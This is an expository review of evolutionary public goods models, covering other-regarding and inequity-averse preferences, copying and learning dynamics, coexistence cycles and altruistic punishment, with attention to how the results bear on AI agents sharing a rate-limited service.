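# Do other-regarding preferences keep cooperation stable among AI agents? Evolutionary public goods models and the evidence from learning agents

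## The game, the preferences and the ways agents change

An agent pool is a set of AI agents, possibly with different developers, users or instructions, that draw on or contribute to the same resource. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, in which many assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service that can handle only so many at a time. An assistant that sends as many requests as it can finishes its user's work sooner, but if too many assistants do this, the service slows down for all of them. The assistants don't know one another, have no way to agree on fair shares, and act too quickly for users to approve each request.

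Shared services already face this kind of load. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers, programs that collect training data for language models, accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, said it had needed 4 million extra processor cores to cope with AI-generated code, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Campbell reported in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (2026) that a new traffic peak also caused "capacity failures" and an outage there. A company like GitHub can reduce the conflict by buying more machines. The conflict is worst where nobody can add capacity as fast as demand grows.

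Evolutionary game theorists have studied such conflicts for decades. They model a population in which successful behaviours spread and unsuccessful ones die out, and ask when cooperation survives. In some of their models, agents that care about others can persist beside selfish ones and raise the general level of cooperation. But most of these models assume that agents copy whoever does well. AI agents mostly change in other ways, or keep the same disposition while their users choose between them, so the result may not hold for AI agents.

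### The public goods game

The standard model of the conflict is the public goods game. Each of G players decides whether to pay a cost c into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, the productivity, and all G players then split it equally, whether or not they paid. A player who takes a share without paying is a free-rider, or in the formal models a defector. If n players contribute, the payoffs are:

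- contributor: r × c × n / G − c
- free-rider: r × c × n / G

With five players, a cost of 1 and a productivity of 3, one contribution becomes 3 and each player receives 0.6. The contributor gives up 1 and gets 0.6 back, a net loss of 0.4, while each of the other four gains 0.6. The group as a whole gains 2.

| Contributors among the five | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
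| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – |

Everyone prefers the bottom row to the top row, yet in every row a player does better by not contributing. This holds whenever r is between 1 and G. When r is above G, a player gets back more from its own contribution than it put in, so the dilemma disappears.

Within any row of the table, a free-rider earns 1 more than a contributor, and an agent that compares itself with others responds to this gap. An agent that compares its own options responds instead to the 0.4 that a free-rider loses by starting to contribute. The loss is only 0.4 because the agent moves down a row and gets 0.6 of its own contribution back.

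In the shared service, an assistant contributes by holding back, which costs it some speed but leaves capacity free for everyone. The public goods game matches this only roughly, because every contribution in the game is worth the same, whereas a rate limit may have no effect until demand passes some level. Willis and colleagues also study a game with such a threshold, and another in which overuse depletes a stock that would otherwise regrow.

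### Self-regarding and other-regarding agents

A self-regarding agent judges outcomes only by its own payoff. It contributes nothing when the game above is played only once. An agent has an other-regarding preference if it gives weight to other players' payoffs, whether because it cares about their gain or because it dislikes unequal outcomes. For software, "preference" can mean the quantity that the agent acts to increase, without implying any feeling.

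The simplest version is a weighted average. Wang and Szolnoki (2024), in *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas*, use the formula

(1 − u) × own payoff + u × average payoff of the others,

where the other-regarding weight u runs from 0 (purely self-regarding) to 1 (the agent ignores its own payoff). Suppose an agent with u = 0.5 decides whether to contribute. Its own payoff falls by 0.4 and the average of the others rises by 0.6, so the weighted payoff changes by 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1, and it contributes. With u = 0.2 the change is −0.2, and it does not. In general an agent that picks the action with the higher weighted payoff contributes when u exceeds 1 − r/G, which is 0.4 here. The number of other contributors does not enter into it.

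Inequity aversion works differently. In the utility function of Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, an agent starts from its own payoff and subtracts a penalty for each difference from another player:

utility = own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

The α term represents disadvantageous inequity aversion, the dislike of being worse off than others, and the β term represents the dislike of being better off. Both averages include all the other players, counting as zero anyone who is not ahead (in the α term) or not behind (in the β term). Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that it is no larger than α because people mind being behind more than being ahead.

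Suppose an agent has α = 1 and β = 0.6. If the other four players all contribute, free-riding yields 2.4 but puts the agent 1 ahead of everyone else, so its utility is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Contributing yields 2.0 with no inequality, so the agent contributes. If one of the other four free-rides, contributing yields 1.4, minus 0.25 for being behind one player in four, which makes 1.15. Free-riding yields 1.8, minus 0.45 for being ahead of three players in four, which makes 1.35, so the agent free-rides too.

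Fehr and Schmidt prove the general result that a player for whom r/G + β is below 1 never contributes, whatever the others do. In the five-player example, this applies to anyone with β below 0.4, and if the group contains two such players, the only equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody gains by changing alone) is that nobody contributes. Sixty per cent of people would fall below 0.4 under the distribution of β that Fehr and Schmidt assumed to match behaviour in bargaining experiments (0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.25 for another 30 per cent and 0.6 for the rest).

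So "other-regarding" covers agents that behave quite differently in the same pool. An agent with a high enough u contributes whatever the others do. An inequity-averse agent contributes only when enough others do, and one that dislikes being behind but not being ahead (β = 0) never contributes in this game.

### Punishment and reciprocity

Altruistic punishment means paying a cost to reduce a free-rider's payoff with no material gain to oneself. A self-regarding agent would not do this in a single round, but an agent that strongly dislikes being behind might. Suppose four of the five players contribute and earn 1.4 each, while the free-rider earns 2.4. A contributor with α = 4 has a utility of 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. If it pays 0.1 to take 1 away from the free-rider, it ends up with 1.3 and trails each of the others by only 0.1, which raises its utility to 0.9. If the same fine costs 0.3, the punisher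 falls so far behind the other contributors that its utility drops to −0.1. It therefore gains from punishing only if the fine costs less than 0.2.

"Altruistic" here refers to who pays and who benefits. The motive in this example is closer to resentment, although the other contributors gain if the free-rider starts contributing. Fehr and Schmidt show that a few such players, whom they call "conditionally cooperative enforcers", can give entirely selfish players a reason to contribute. They built the model partly to explain why people in laboratory games contribute far more when they can punish.

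An agent reciprocates when it makes its contribution depend on what others contribute, and such an agent is called a conditional cooperator. The inequity-averse agent above is one, but agents can reciprocate for other reasons. Fehr and Schmidt contrast their model with one by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which people want to be kind to those who treat them fairly and to hurt those who do not, so intentions matter as well as outcomes. A purely self-regarding agent can also reciprocate in a repeated game, if contributing now keeps others contributing later. An agent that reciprocates therefore does not necessarily have other-regarding preferences, which makes experiments on AI agents harder to interpret.

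### Four ways a population can change

The formulas describe what an agent with a given preference would like. Whether agents with that preference will still be around later depends on how the population changes.

**Copying.** In most evolutionary models an agent looks at another agent and takes over its strategy with a probability that rises with how much better the other one does. The usual formula is the Fermi rule:

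probability of adoption = 1 / (1 + exp(−(other's payoff − own payoff) / κ)).

The parameter κ measures noise, and Wang and Szolnoki set it to 0.1. At that level, a contributor that compares itself with a free-rider earning 1 more in the same group switches to free-riding with a probability of 99.995 per cent. The probability falls to 73 per cent at κ = 1 and approaches 50 per cent when κ is very large.

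Productivity has no effect on that gap, because all members of a group receive the same share of the pot, which cancels when two of them compare payoffs. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that if the whole population plays as one group and random switching favours neither action, the long-run share of contributors under this kind of copying cannot exceed one half. This holds even when r is larger than G and each player would gain by contributing. Copying can favour contributors only if agents play in different groups, so that contributors in cooperative groups earn more than free-riders in uncooperative ones. Wang and Szolnoki get this effect by placing agents on a grid where each plays with its neighbours.

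In Wang and Szolnoki's model, which mixes contributors and free-riders of both preferences, an agent copies another's action and preference together, so a preference can spread or die out. An other-regarding agent uses the weighted payoff when it decides whom to copy, and it turns self-regarding if a self-regarding neighbour scores better on that measure. Copying cannot introduce a strategy that nobody in the population already plays, which is why *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls imitation "non-innovative".

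Copying partly describes how people choose strategies. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62 per cent of strategic choices. They add that people often respond to what others do rather than to what others earn, which they usually cannot see. The assistants on the shared service cannot see one another's payoffs either.

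**Learning from reward.** A reinforcement learner tries actions and shifts towards those that have brought the most reward. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates the value of each action in each situation. After every round, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus a discounted estimate of what it can earn next. It doesn't need to know what others earn. If such an agent ignores the future and the others' behaviour stays the same, its estimate for contributing settles 0.4 below its estimate for free-riding. That gap shrinks as productivity rises and vanishes when r reaches G, so productivity affects a learner in a way that it does not affect a copier in a single group.

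Learning changes how an agent behaves but not how its reward is defined. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) describe the usual way to make that reward other-regarding, which is to add a term to the agent's objective that depends on how the other agents are doing. They test a benevolent term, a weighted one and Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. The designer sets the weights in this term, so an agent with a large weight on others may earn very little for itself but cannot learn to care less about them. The preference changes only if the designer sees the results and trains the next agent differently.

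**Adapting in context.** A language model can change its behaviour in response to text it reads during a run, such as instructions, the record of earlier rounds or messages from other agents. Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same, and the change normally disappears when the text is removed. It is hard to say whether the model's preference changes too. Suppose a model instructed to act for the good of the group reads that three others free-rode and then stops contributing. It may have the same aim as before and pursue it conditionally, or the record of free-riding may have outweighed the instruction. Its contributions look the same in both cases. Willis and colleagues avoid the problem by having each model write its strategy as a program before play begins. The program can react to earlier rounds, but its rules cannot change.

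**Users replacing agents.** A user whose assistant does poorly can switch to another model or give the assistant different instructions. The mix of dispositions in the pool can therefore shift even if each assistant keeps its own. This resembles copying, except that users do the copying, and Willis and colleagues model it with the Fermi rule. It needs less information than copying between agents, since users can tell each other which assistant they have and how satisfied they are.

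In Wang and Szolnoki's model, an other-regarding agent makes the comparison by its own other-regarding standard, whereas here the user makes it, presumably by how well the assistant served that user. An assistant that holds back for the sake of strangers would then get no credit for their gains. This seems to make the environment harder for other-regarding agents, unless users themselves care about the shared service or the benefits of restraint go mostly to users whose assistants hold back.

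### Three claims to test

The hopeful result from the copying models is really three claims, and they can fail separately.

1. **Both types persist.** Other-regarding and self-regarding agents remain in the population over the long run, at steady shares or in repeating cycles. This is coexistence. It is a real test only where the mix can change. If a designer trains half the agents with a social term and half without, and nobody replaces any of them, both types persist by construction.
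2. **Cooperation is higher than among selfish agents alone.** The right comparison is a pool of self-regarding agents with the same productivity, group size and way of changing. The claim could hold without coexistence, if other-regarding agents took over completely. It could also fail despite coexistence, if the other-regarding agents were inequity-averse and stopped contributing once they met free-riders.
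3. **Punishment or reciprocity protects cooperation.** Contributions should stay up when free-riders enter the pool, and should fall if agents lose the ability to punish or to respond to what others do. Punishment has a difficulty of its own here. An agent that contributes but never punishes enjoys the same protection without paying for it, so punishers can lose ground to other contributors even while they keep the free-riders in check.

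## Coexistence when agents copy each other

Wang and Szolnoki put self-regarding and other-regarding agents into one population, let them copy each other, and recorded which kinds survived. Their model bears on the first two claims, that both kinds persist and that cooperation is higher than among selfish agents alone. It cannot test the third because it includes neither punishment nor reciprocity. Contributors contribute in every game and free-riders never do, whatever the others do.

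### Four types on a grid

Each agent has an action and a preference, so there are four types: self-regarding contributors, other-regarding contributors, self-regarding free-riders and other-regarding free-riders. ("Selfish" below is short for self-regarding.)

An agent can be both other-regarding and a free-rider because its preference plays no part in how it picks its action. It acquires both the action and the preference by copying, and the preference then governs whom it copies next. An other-regarding agent with u = 1 tends to copy a neighbour if the agents around that neighbour earn more on average than the agents around itself.

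In this comparison, an other-regarding contributor oddly counts a neighboring free-rider's high payoff as a reason to keep contributing, because the free-rider is one of the agents around it. The contributor's own low payoff, in turn, counts against copying the free-rider.

The agents sit on a square grid, typically 300 by 300. Each forms a group of five with its four nearest neighbours and also belongs to the four groups centred on those neighbours. Its payoff is the average over these five games. The simulation repeatedly picks a random agent and one of its neighbours, and the agent copies the neighbour with a probability set by the Fermi rule. Wang and Szolnoki started from a random mix of the four types, gave each agent an average of at least 100,000 chances to copy, and measured each type's share over the last 20,000.

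They also let productivity depend on preference. A selfish agent's contribution is multiplied by r0 and an other-regarding agent's by r1. This "technical modification", as they call it, lets them make one type's contributions less productive and test how large a disadvantage that type can withstand.

### Which types survive

When r0 and r1 are equal, everyone free-rides at low productivity, everyone contributes at high productivity, and the two actions coexist in between. As u rises, full cooperation becomes possible at a lower productivity, and the share of contributors in the mixed range increases. At u = 0 the two preferences are identical and the model reduces to the ordinary game among selfish agents. Comparing higher values of u with u = 0 therefore keeps group size, productivity and the way of changing the same, as the second claim requires, and the claim holds on the grid.

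Wang and Szolnoki then set u = 1 and varied r0 and r1 separately. Other-regarding free-riders die out wherever contributors survive, because they readily copy contributors, whose neighbours do better, while contributors rarely copy them. Neither type of free-rider has an advantage over the other, since neither benefits anyone. If productivity is so low that all contributors disappear first, everybody earns zero and copying becomes random. Selfish free-riders then usually take over because there are more of them by that point.

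Other-regarding contributors can survive at a productivity too low for selfish contributors, because they don't easily turn into free-riders. They can even displace more productive selfish contributors. They coexist with selfish free-riders on the grid over a wide range of productivities, including cases where r0 equals r1. So the first claim also holds on the grid, in the sense that selfish and other-regarding types can persist together without unequal productivities.

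### Regions that invade each other

Both kinds of contributor coexist with selfish free-riders only in a narrow band where r0 is slightly above r1. In Wang and Szolnoki's example, where r0 = 4.0 and r1 = 3.5, the grid splits into regions of selfish contributors and regions of other-regarding contributors, with strips of free-riders running through both. These strips are wide among selfish contributors, who often copy a free-rider that earns more, and thin among other-regarding contributors.

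Other-regarding and selfish contributors keep displacing each other. Other-regarding contributors enter selfish regions through the wide cracks, where they replace free-riders, and then keep the remaining cracks narrow. Selfish contributors regain territory where the two types meet. Their contributions are worth more to everyone nearby, so even other-regarding agents judge them better to copy and become selfish themselves. But selfish contributors can't keep the cracks narrow, so free-riders spread through the regained territory until the cracks are wide enough for other-regarding contributors to return. This cycle continues indefinitely at different places on the grid, while the overall share of each type stays roughly steady.

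It also explains why raising r0 can lower cooperation. With r1 at 3.5, other-regarding contributors fill the grid when r0 is low. Once r0 is high enough for selfish contributors to displace some of them, free-riders follow, and their share grows with r0 as long as all three types coexist. After the other-regarding contributors disappear, raising r0 further reduces free-riding. With r1 at 3, the three types do not coexist at any r0, and the share of free-riders jumps up at a critical value of r0.

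These results depend on other-regarding contributors being much better than selfish ones at resisting free-riders. When Wang and Szolnoki lowered u to 0.5, other-regarding contributors needed higher productivity to survive, and the band where all three types coexist became much narrower.

### Why contributors can spread while earning less

The grid has too many local arrangements for an exact solution, so Wang and Szolnoki also analysed an infinite, well-mixed population. In this population, each agent plays in many groups of G with randomly chosen members, and agents compare their average payoffs across those groups.

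Take a selfish free-rider and an other-regarding contributor, with a cost of 1. On average they meet the same mix of co-players, so the only difference between them is the contributor's own contribution. The contributor pays 1 and gets r1/G back, and each of its co-players also gets r1/G. The two agents therefore see different gaps when they look at each other:

- The selfish free-rider compares own payoffs. The contributor's is higher by r1/G − 1, which is negative whenever r1 is below G.
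- The other-regarding contributor considers what it would gain for itself by free-riding, 1 − r1/G, with weight 1 − u, and what each co-player would lose, r1/G, with weight u. The total is (1 − u) − r1/G.

Under the Fermi rule a larger gap means a higher probability of copying. Contributors spread at the free-riders' expense if the first gap is larger than the second:

r1/G − 1 > (1 − u) − r1/G, which gives r1 > (1 − u/2)G.

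With G = 5, the productivity threshold is 2.5 at u = 1 and 3.75 at u = 0.5. At u = 0 it is 5, the productivity at which the dilemma disappears anyway. An agent that chose its own action by the same weighted payoff would contribute at any productivity above (1 − u)G, which is 2.5 at u = 0.5, so cooperation requires higher productivity when agents copy each other.

With r1 = 3, u = 1 and κ = 0.1, the free-rider sees a gap of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and copies the contributor with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8 per cent. The contributor sees a gap of −0.6 and copies the free-rider with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.25 per cent. When the two types meet, roughly seven free-riders become contributors for every contributor that becomes a free-rider. Contributors spread, although each earns 0.4 less than a free-rider.

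Each agent that switches here makes a mistake by its own standard, because the free-rider gives up income and the contributor makes its co-players worse off. Selfish free-riders convert only because copying is noisy, and contributors spread because they make the mistake less often. If κ falls to 0.05, the probability of switching drops to about 0.03 per cent for free-riders and 0.0006 per cent for contributors. The ratio favours contributors even more, but free-riders convert about fifty times more slowly than before. Wang and Szolnoki prove that the threshold is the same at every noise level. Without noise, though, neither type would ever copy the other, and their shares would stay where they started.

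The result also depends on agents comparing averages from different groups. If the two agents instead play in the same group and compare their payoffs there, the free-rider is ahead by 1 and copies the contributor with a probability of only 0.0045 per cent. The contributor's co-players are ahead of the free-rider's by only 0.25 on average, because one fewer of them has paid. A contributor with u = 1 therefore copies the free-rider 7.6 per cent of the time. Free-riding wins easily, and no productivity or allowed value of u can reverse this, because u would have to exceed 1.6. Assistants that all draw on one service resemble this single group more than a population playing in many random groups of five.

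### Cycles among three types

In the well-mixed population, the three-type phase requires

(1 − u/2)G < r1 < r0 < G.

Under these conditions each type loses to one of the others. Wang and Szolnoki give an example with r0 = 3.5, r1 = 3, u = 1 and κ = 0.1, for which their formulas yield these probabilities:

| First agent | Second agent | First copies second | Second copies first |
|---|---|---|---|
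| Selfish contributor | Selfish free-rider | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Other-regarding contributor | Selfish contributor | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Selfish free-rider | Other-regarding contributor | 1.8% | 0.25% |

In every row, the second agent's type gains share. Free-riders replace selfish contributors, other-regarding contributors replace free-riders, and selfish contributors replace other-regarding ones. The three types' shares therefore keep oscillating.

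Biologists know these equations as the cyclic Lotka–Volterra model, in which three species beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) give a formula for the point around which the shares cycle. Each type's share at that point depends on how fast one of the other two types replaces the other. For the example above, the formula gives about 65 per cent other-regarding contributors, 33 per cent free-riders and 1 per cent selfish contributors. Selfish contributors are so rare because other-regarding contributors replace free-riders so slowly.

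By the same formula, a rise in r0 can sharply reduce cooperation. If r0 goes from 3.5 to 4.5 and everything else stays the same, the free-riders' share at the centre of the cycle doubles to about 65 per cent, the other-regarding contributors' share halves, and the selfish contributors' share stays at 1 per cent. The selfish contributors' higher productivity speeds up the replacement of other-regarding contributors, but free-riders gain the share that those contributors lose.

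Lowering u from 1 to 0.5 raises the minimum r1 for the cycle from 2.5 to 3.75 and leaves only a quarter of the original range of r0 and r1 in which it occurs. If r0 and r1 are equal, the cycle disappears. Free-riders replace the selfish contributors, other-regarding contributors replace the free-riders, and almost everyone ends up as an other-regarding contributor. Lasting coexistence in a well-mixed population therefore depends on the two productivities being unequal.

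Coexistence also depends on the population being infinite. The oscillation does not tend to return to its centre, so in a finite population chance moves the shares into wider cycles until a type disappears. Reichenbach and colleagues show that two of the three types eventually die out, and they cite laboratory experiments in which three strains of bacteria in a well-mixed flask ended the same way. In a pool of 100 agents, a 1 per cent share is a single agent. Selfish contributors would probably vanish early, and other-regarding contributors would then take over from the free-riders. This agrees with the "law of the weakest" described in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (2008), under which the type that conquers most slowly is the most likely to survive in well-mixed populations of more than about 100. The match is not exact, because conquest goes only one way in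 that model, whereas Wang and Szolnoki's agents sometimes copy against the prevailing direction. The pool would end up with full cooperation but no coexistence, so the second claim would hold and the first would fail.

### Earlier models with fraternal players

Szolnoki had already studied other-regarding players on a grid, but without copying. In *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2011), each player played two-player games with its four neighbours. A player's weighted payoff combined its own income with its co-players' income, and all players used the same weights. A player considering a new action calculated how the switch would change its weighted payoff, and was more likely to switch the larger the improvement. Total income was highest when players weighted their own and their co-players' income equally, an attitude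 Szabó and Szolnoki call fraternal.

Giving full weight to the others' payoffs could bring back a dilemma. In some games a player earns most as the only cooperator, so two players who each care only about the other both defect and end up with nothing. Szabó and Szolnoki call this the "lovers' dilemma". It cannot arise in the public goods game, because a contribution always raises the others' payoffs. This is why cooperation still improved when Wang and Szolnoki raised u to 1.

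Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó (2013), in *Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas*, mixed selfish and fraternal players on a grid and let them change their attitude as well as their action. All players' contributions were equally productive. At low noise, selfish free-riders and fraternal contributors formed a chessboard pattern across a range of games that includes the two-player public goods game with r between 1 and 2. Half the players contribute in this pattern, whereas selfish players alone would all free-ride. Coexistence therefore doesn't require copying or unequal productivities.

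However, fraternal players survive there because exploited players rate their own situation higher after turning fraternal. A player adopts a new attitude if its utility improves, and it measures each attitude's utility by that attitude's own standard. A contributor surrounded by free-riders does badly in selfish terms. If it turns fraternal, it counts half of its joint income with each neighbour, so its utility rises although nobody's payoff has changed. A free-rider gets more utility by staying selfish and counting the whole gain as its own.

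### Does the model explain real unselfishness?

Wang and Szolnoki conclude that their model can explain real-life observations that "strongly unselfish acts among competitors could be favored by evolution". They add that everyone, including the other-regarding agent, earns more than under a selfish preference. This holds when comparing whole populations. With r1 = 3, each member of a population of other-regarding contributors earns 2, while members of a population of selfish free-riders earn nothing. But any single contributor would still gain 0.4 by free-riding, so the higher average cannot explain why the preference spreads.

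The model assumes that selfish and other-regarding contributors differ in productivity. Wang and Szolnoki call identical productivities "unrealistic", but they don't explain why the value of a contribution should depend on its motive. The difference might represent skill, but an agent in the model acquires the productivity r0 as soon as it copies a selfish contributor, and skill can't usually be acquired that quickly. The assumption also has no obvious counterpart among assistants that share a service, because holding back a request frees the same capacity whatever the reason. The finding that r0 can exceed r1 without driving out other-regarding contributors is still useful because it shows how large a disadvantage they can withstand. The cycle of three types is more doubtful as an explanation of real behavior, since it occurs only if selfish contributors are more productive.

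The outcome depends much more on the copying rule. An other-regarding contributor tends to keep contributing because it judges free-riders by its own preferences, and they score badly. If agents were instead replaced according to their own payoffs, as when poorer agents leave fewer offspring, the contributor's preferences would no longer matter. With r1 = 3 and κ = 0.1, a free-rider would replace it with a probability of 98.2 per cent instead of 0.25 per cent. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, explains that when altruists do worse than they would by being selfish, altruism can evolve only if altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance. In the well-mixed model, contributors do worse than they would by free-riding and groups form at random, yet contributors spread, which could not happen under selection on payoffs.

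Other traits besides concern for others would also benefit under this rule. An agent's strategy spreads when others copy the agent more often than it copies them, so any agent that rarely copies has an advantage. A free-rider that never copied anyone would never become a contributor, but other-regarding contributors would occasionally copy it by mistake, so its strategy would eventually take over the well-mixed population. Wang and Szolnoki's agents can have only two preferences, and neither is a refusal to copy. Their model shows that an other-regarding preference can protect cooperation among agents that already decide whom to copy by looking at others' welfare, but it doesn't explain why agents would decide that way.

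A newer model, from *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), does let the copying rule evolve, and it gives every contribution the same productivity. Each agent belongs to several groups at once and has both an action and a rule for choosing whom to copy. Under an individual-based rule, the agent picks one of its groups at random and favours the high earners in it. Under a group-based rule, it favours groups with high average payoffs and then copies any member. A combined rule favours successful groups and high earners within them. The agent copies both the action and the rule of the member it chooses.

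When every agent used the group-based rule, contributors outnumbered free-riders in five networks of political collaboration once r exceeded about 10 per cent of the average group size. The threshold was 85 per cent under the combined rule and 121 per cent under the individual-based rule, a level at which contributors get back at least what they put in. The group-based rule favours contributors because groups with many of them have higher average payoffs, even though free-riders earn the most within each group.

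When the three rules compete, contributors are also more likely to carry the group-based rule than either of the others, so cooperation and this way of copying support each other. The margin is small, though. In one co-authorship network, contributors with the group-based rule made up 15.1 per cent of the population, against 12.8 and 12.7 per cent for contributors with the other two, and free-riders were still in the majority. Agents in this model also occasionally switch to random types, so no type can disappear for good and the model cannot be used to test coexistence. When the rules compete and everyone belongs to one group, contributors stay below half the population, much as Foster and colleagues found for ordinary copying.

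Wang and colleagues also asked language models from six families, including Claude, Gemini and GPT, which of the three rules they would prefer. On average, the models ranked the combined rule first and the group-based rule last, though the differences were modest. The models only stated preferences and did not copy anyone, but their answers provide no evidence that language models would favour the rule that helps cooperation most.

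People don't seem to follow such a rule consistently either. Smith concludes that people appear to evaluate and shape their groups' norms for self-interested reasons where they can. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) examined why contributions in laboratory games usually decline over time. Earlier experiments had mostly shown players both their own payoffs and their groupmates' decisions, so disappointed altruists could not be told apart from confused players who were learning which choices earned them more. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information in a repeated game and found that learning from one's own payoffs mattered more than responding to groupmates' decisions. Selfish agents in Wang and Szolnoki's model also go by their own payoffs, and cooperation survives there because other-regarding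 contributors do not.

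## How punishment and reciprocity evolve in public goods models

In Wang and Szolnoki's model, a contributor can respond to a free-rider only by declining to copy it. In laboratory games, by contrast, many people pay to punish free-riders, even strangers from whom they have nothing to gain. Evolutionary models have to explain why such punishers don't die out.

### What people do when they can punish

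In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; journal version 2000), Fehr and Gächter put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens per round. Each token put in the common pot returned 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. In one version of the game, players then saw what each groupmate had contributed and could pay to reduce that groupmate's earnings. Fehr and Gächter used the same game in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), where each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

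Without punishment, contributions fell from round to round. In the last of the six rounds of the 2002 experiment, about three-quarters of the players contributed 5 tokens or fewer. With punishment, contributions rose, and nearly four-fifths contributed 15 tokens or more in the last round. In the earlier experiment, groups that stayed together and could punish came close to full contribution. Players punished a groupmate more heavily the further that groupmate had fallen short, even when Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round, so that any later improvement in the target's behaviour would benefit someone other than the punisher.

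But some players punish people who contributed as much as they did, or more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game in 16 cities and counted how often this happened. It was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat. Average contributions with punishment ranged from about 6 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Punishment therefore protects contributions only where people use it mostly against free-riders.

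### The second-order problem

In the earlier example of a fine that costs 0.1, the punisher ends up with 1.3 while the other three contributors each keep 1.4. Agents that copy high earners will tend to copy these second-order free-riders, who contribute but don't punish. Once they have replaced the punishers, ordinary free-riders can return.

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, point out that the disadvantage of punishers relative to other contributors can be much smaller than that of contributors relative to free-riders. A contributor earns less than a free-rider in its group by the full cost of contributing, however many free-riders there are. The gap between punishers and other contributors shrinks as there are fewer free-riders to punish, and disappears when there are none.

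Janssen, Manning and Udiani, in *The effect of social preferences on the evolution of cooperation*, rebuilt the model with a contribution cost of 0.2 and a punishment cost of 0.2 times the share of free-riders in the group. If 5 per cent of the group free-ride, a punisher loses 0.01 relative to other contributors, a twentieth of the cost of contributing. Each free-rider loses 0.8 times the share of punishers, so once a quarter of the group punish, free-riders earn no more than contributors who don't punish.

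Punishers still become less common, but so slowly that a weak force in their favour can offset the decline. In Boyd and colleagues' model this force is occasional conflict between two groups, in which the winner replaces the loser. The group with more contributors is more likely to win, and it always wins if all of its members contribute and none of its rival's do. Janssen and colleagues simulated 128 groups, each with a 1.5 per cent chance of a conflict per generation. Boyd and colleagues found that punishment allowed cooperation to last in considerably larger groups, whereas without it cooperation lasted only in small ones.

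This works only if the groups stay different from one another. Agents in the simulation copy almost entirely within their own group. When Janssen and colleagues made copying between groups more common, cooperation fell because free-riding spread from group to group before conflicts could eliminate it. Assistants that share a single online service have no rival group, so this remedy would not be available to them.

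Bowles and Gintis (2004), in *The evolution of strong reciprocity*, replace the fine with expulsion. Their simulated groups contain three types:

- Reciprocators contribute and pay to punish those who don't.
- Cooperators contribute but never punish, so they are second-order free-riders.
- Selfish agents shirk as often as it pays, given the risk of expulsion.

An expelled agent does worse because it must live outside any group for a time. Selfish agents therefore contribute most of the time if their group has many reciprocators. If cooperators displace the reciprocators, the selfish agents notice that the risk of expulsion has fallen and shirk more, and the whole group suffers. Groups that become too small disband, and migrants take their place. However, Bowles and Gintis report that reciprocators can spread even without groups dying out in this way.

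All three types survived in the simulations. A little over a third of the agents were selfish, about as many were reciprocators, and about a quarter were cooperators. Agents shirked only about a tenth of the time. This coexistence fits the first claim. The high level of contributions depends on punishment, which fits the third claim, but also on selfish agents being able to work out when shirking is too risky. Selfish agents that always free-ride, like those on Wang and Szolnoki's grid, would not respond to the threat of punishment.

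### Which preference leads to human levels of punishment?

Boyd and colleagues, like Bowles and Gintis, start with agents that punish and ask whether those agents survive. In *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, Hetzer and Sornette (2009) instead start with agents that neither contribute nor punish, and ask which preference would lead them to punish as much as people do.

The ratio k measures punishment as the number of tokens a player spends on fining a groupmate for each token by which the groupmate contributed less than the player. Among Fehr and Gächter's players, k averaged about 0.2. At that ratio, a player who contributed 20 tokens would spend 2 on fining a groupmate who contributed 10, and the groupmate would lose 6.

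Each simulated agent has its own k and its own contribution level m, and plays Fehr and Gächter's game in a group of four. Both traits start at zero and change in two ways:

1. **Adjustment.** An agent that earns less than it needs to consume changes m by a small random amount, up or down. An agent that is dissatisfied in a sense that depends on its preference changes k in the same way.
2. **Replacement.** An agent has to consume as much as its group's average wealth has grown, so it must roughly keep pace with the group. If its wealth drops below zero it dies, and a newcomer takes over the average traits of the survivors, in some versions with random variation.

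The preference only determines when an agent is dissatisfied with its k. Hetzer and Sornette stress that they don't add a term to a utility function, as Fehr and Schmidt do. They distinguish inequality, which is a difference in earnings, from inequity, which is a difference in earnings that contributions don't justify. After a million rounds, the five types had ended up in different places:

| Preference | The agent changes k when | Punishment that evolved |
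|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding | it earns less than it needs to consume | Very little |
| Inequality-averse | its earnings differ from the others' average by more than a set tolerance | More with a smaller tolerance, but no tolerance tested matched people |
| Inequity-averse | it contributed at least as much as the others and earned no more, or contributed no more and earned at least as much | Far more than in people |
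| Averse to disadvantageous inequality | it earned less than the others | Far more than in people |
| Averse to disadvantageous inequity | it contributed at least as much as the others and earned no more | k most often near 0.2, as in people |

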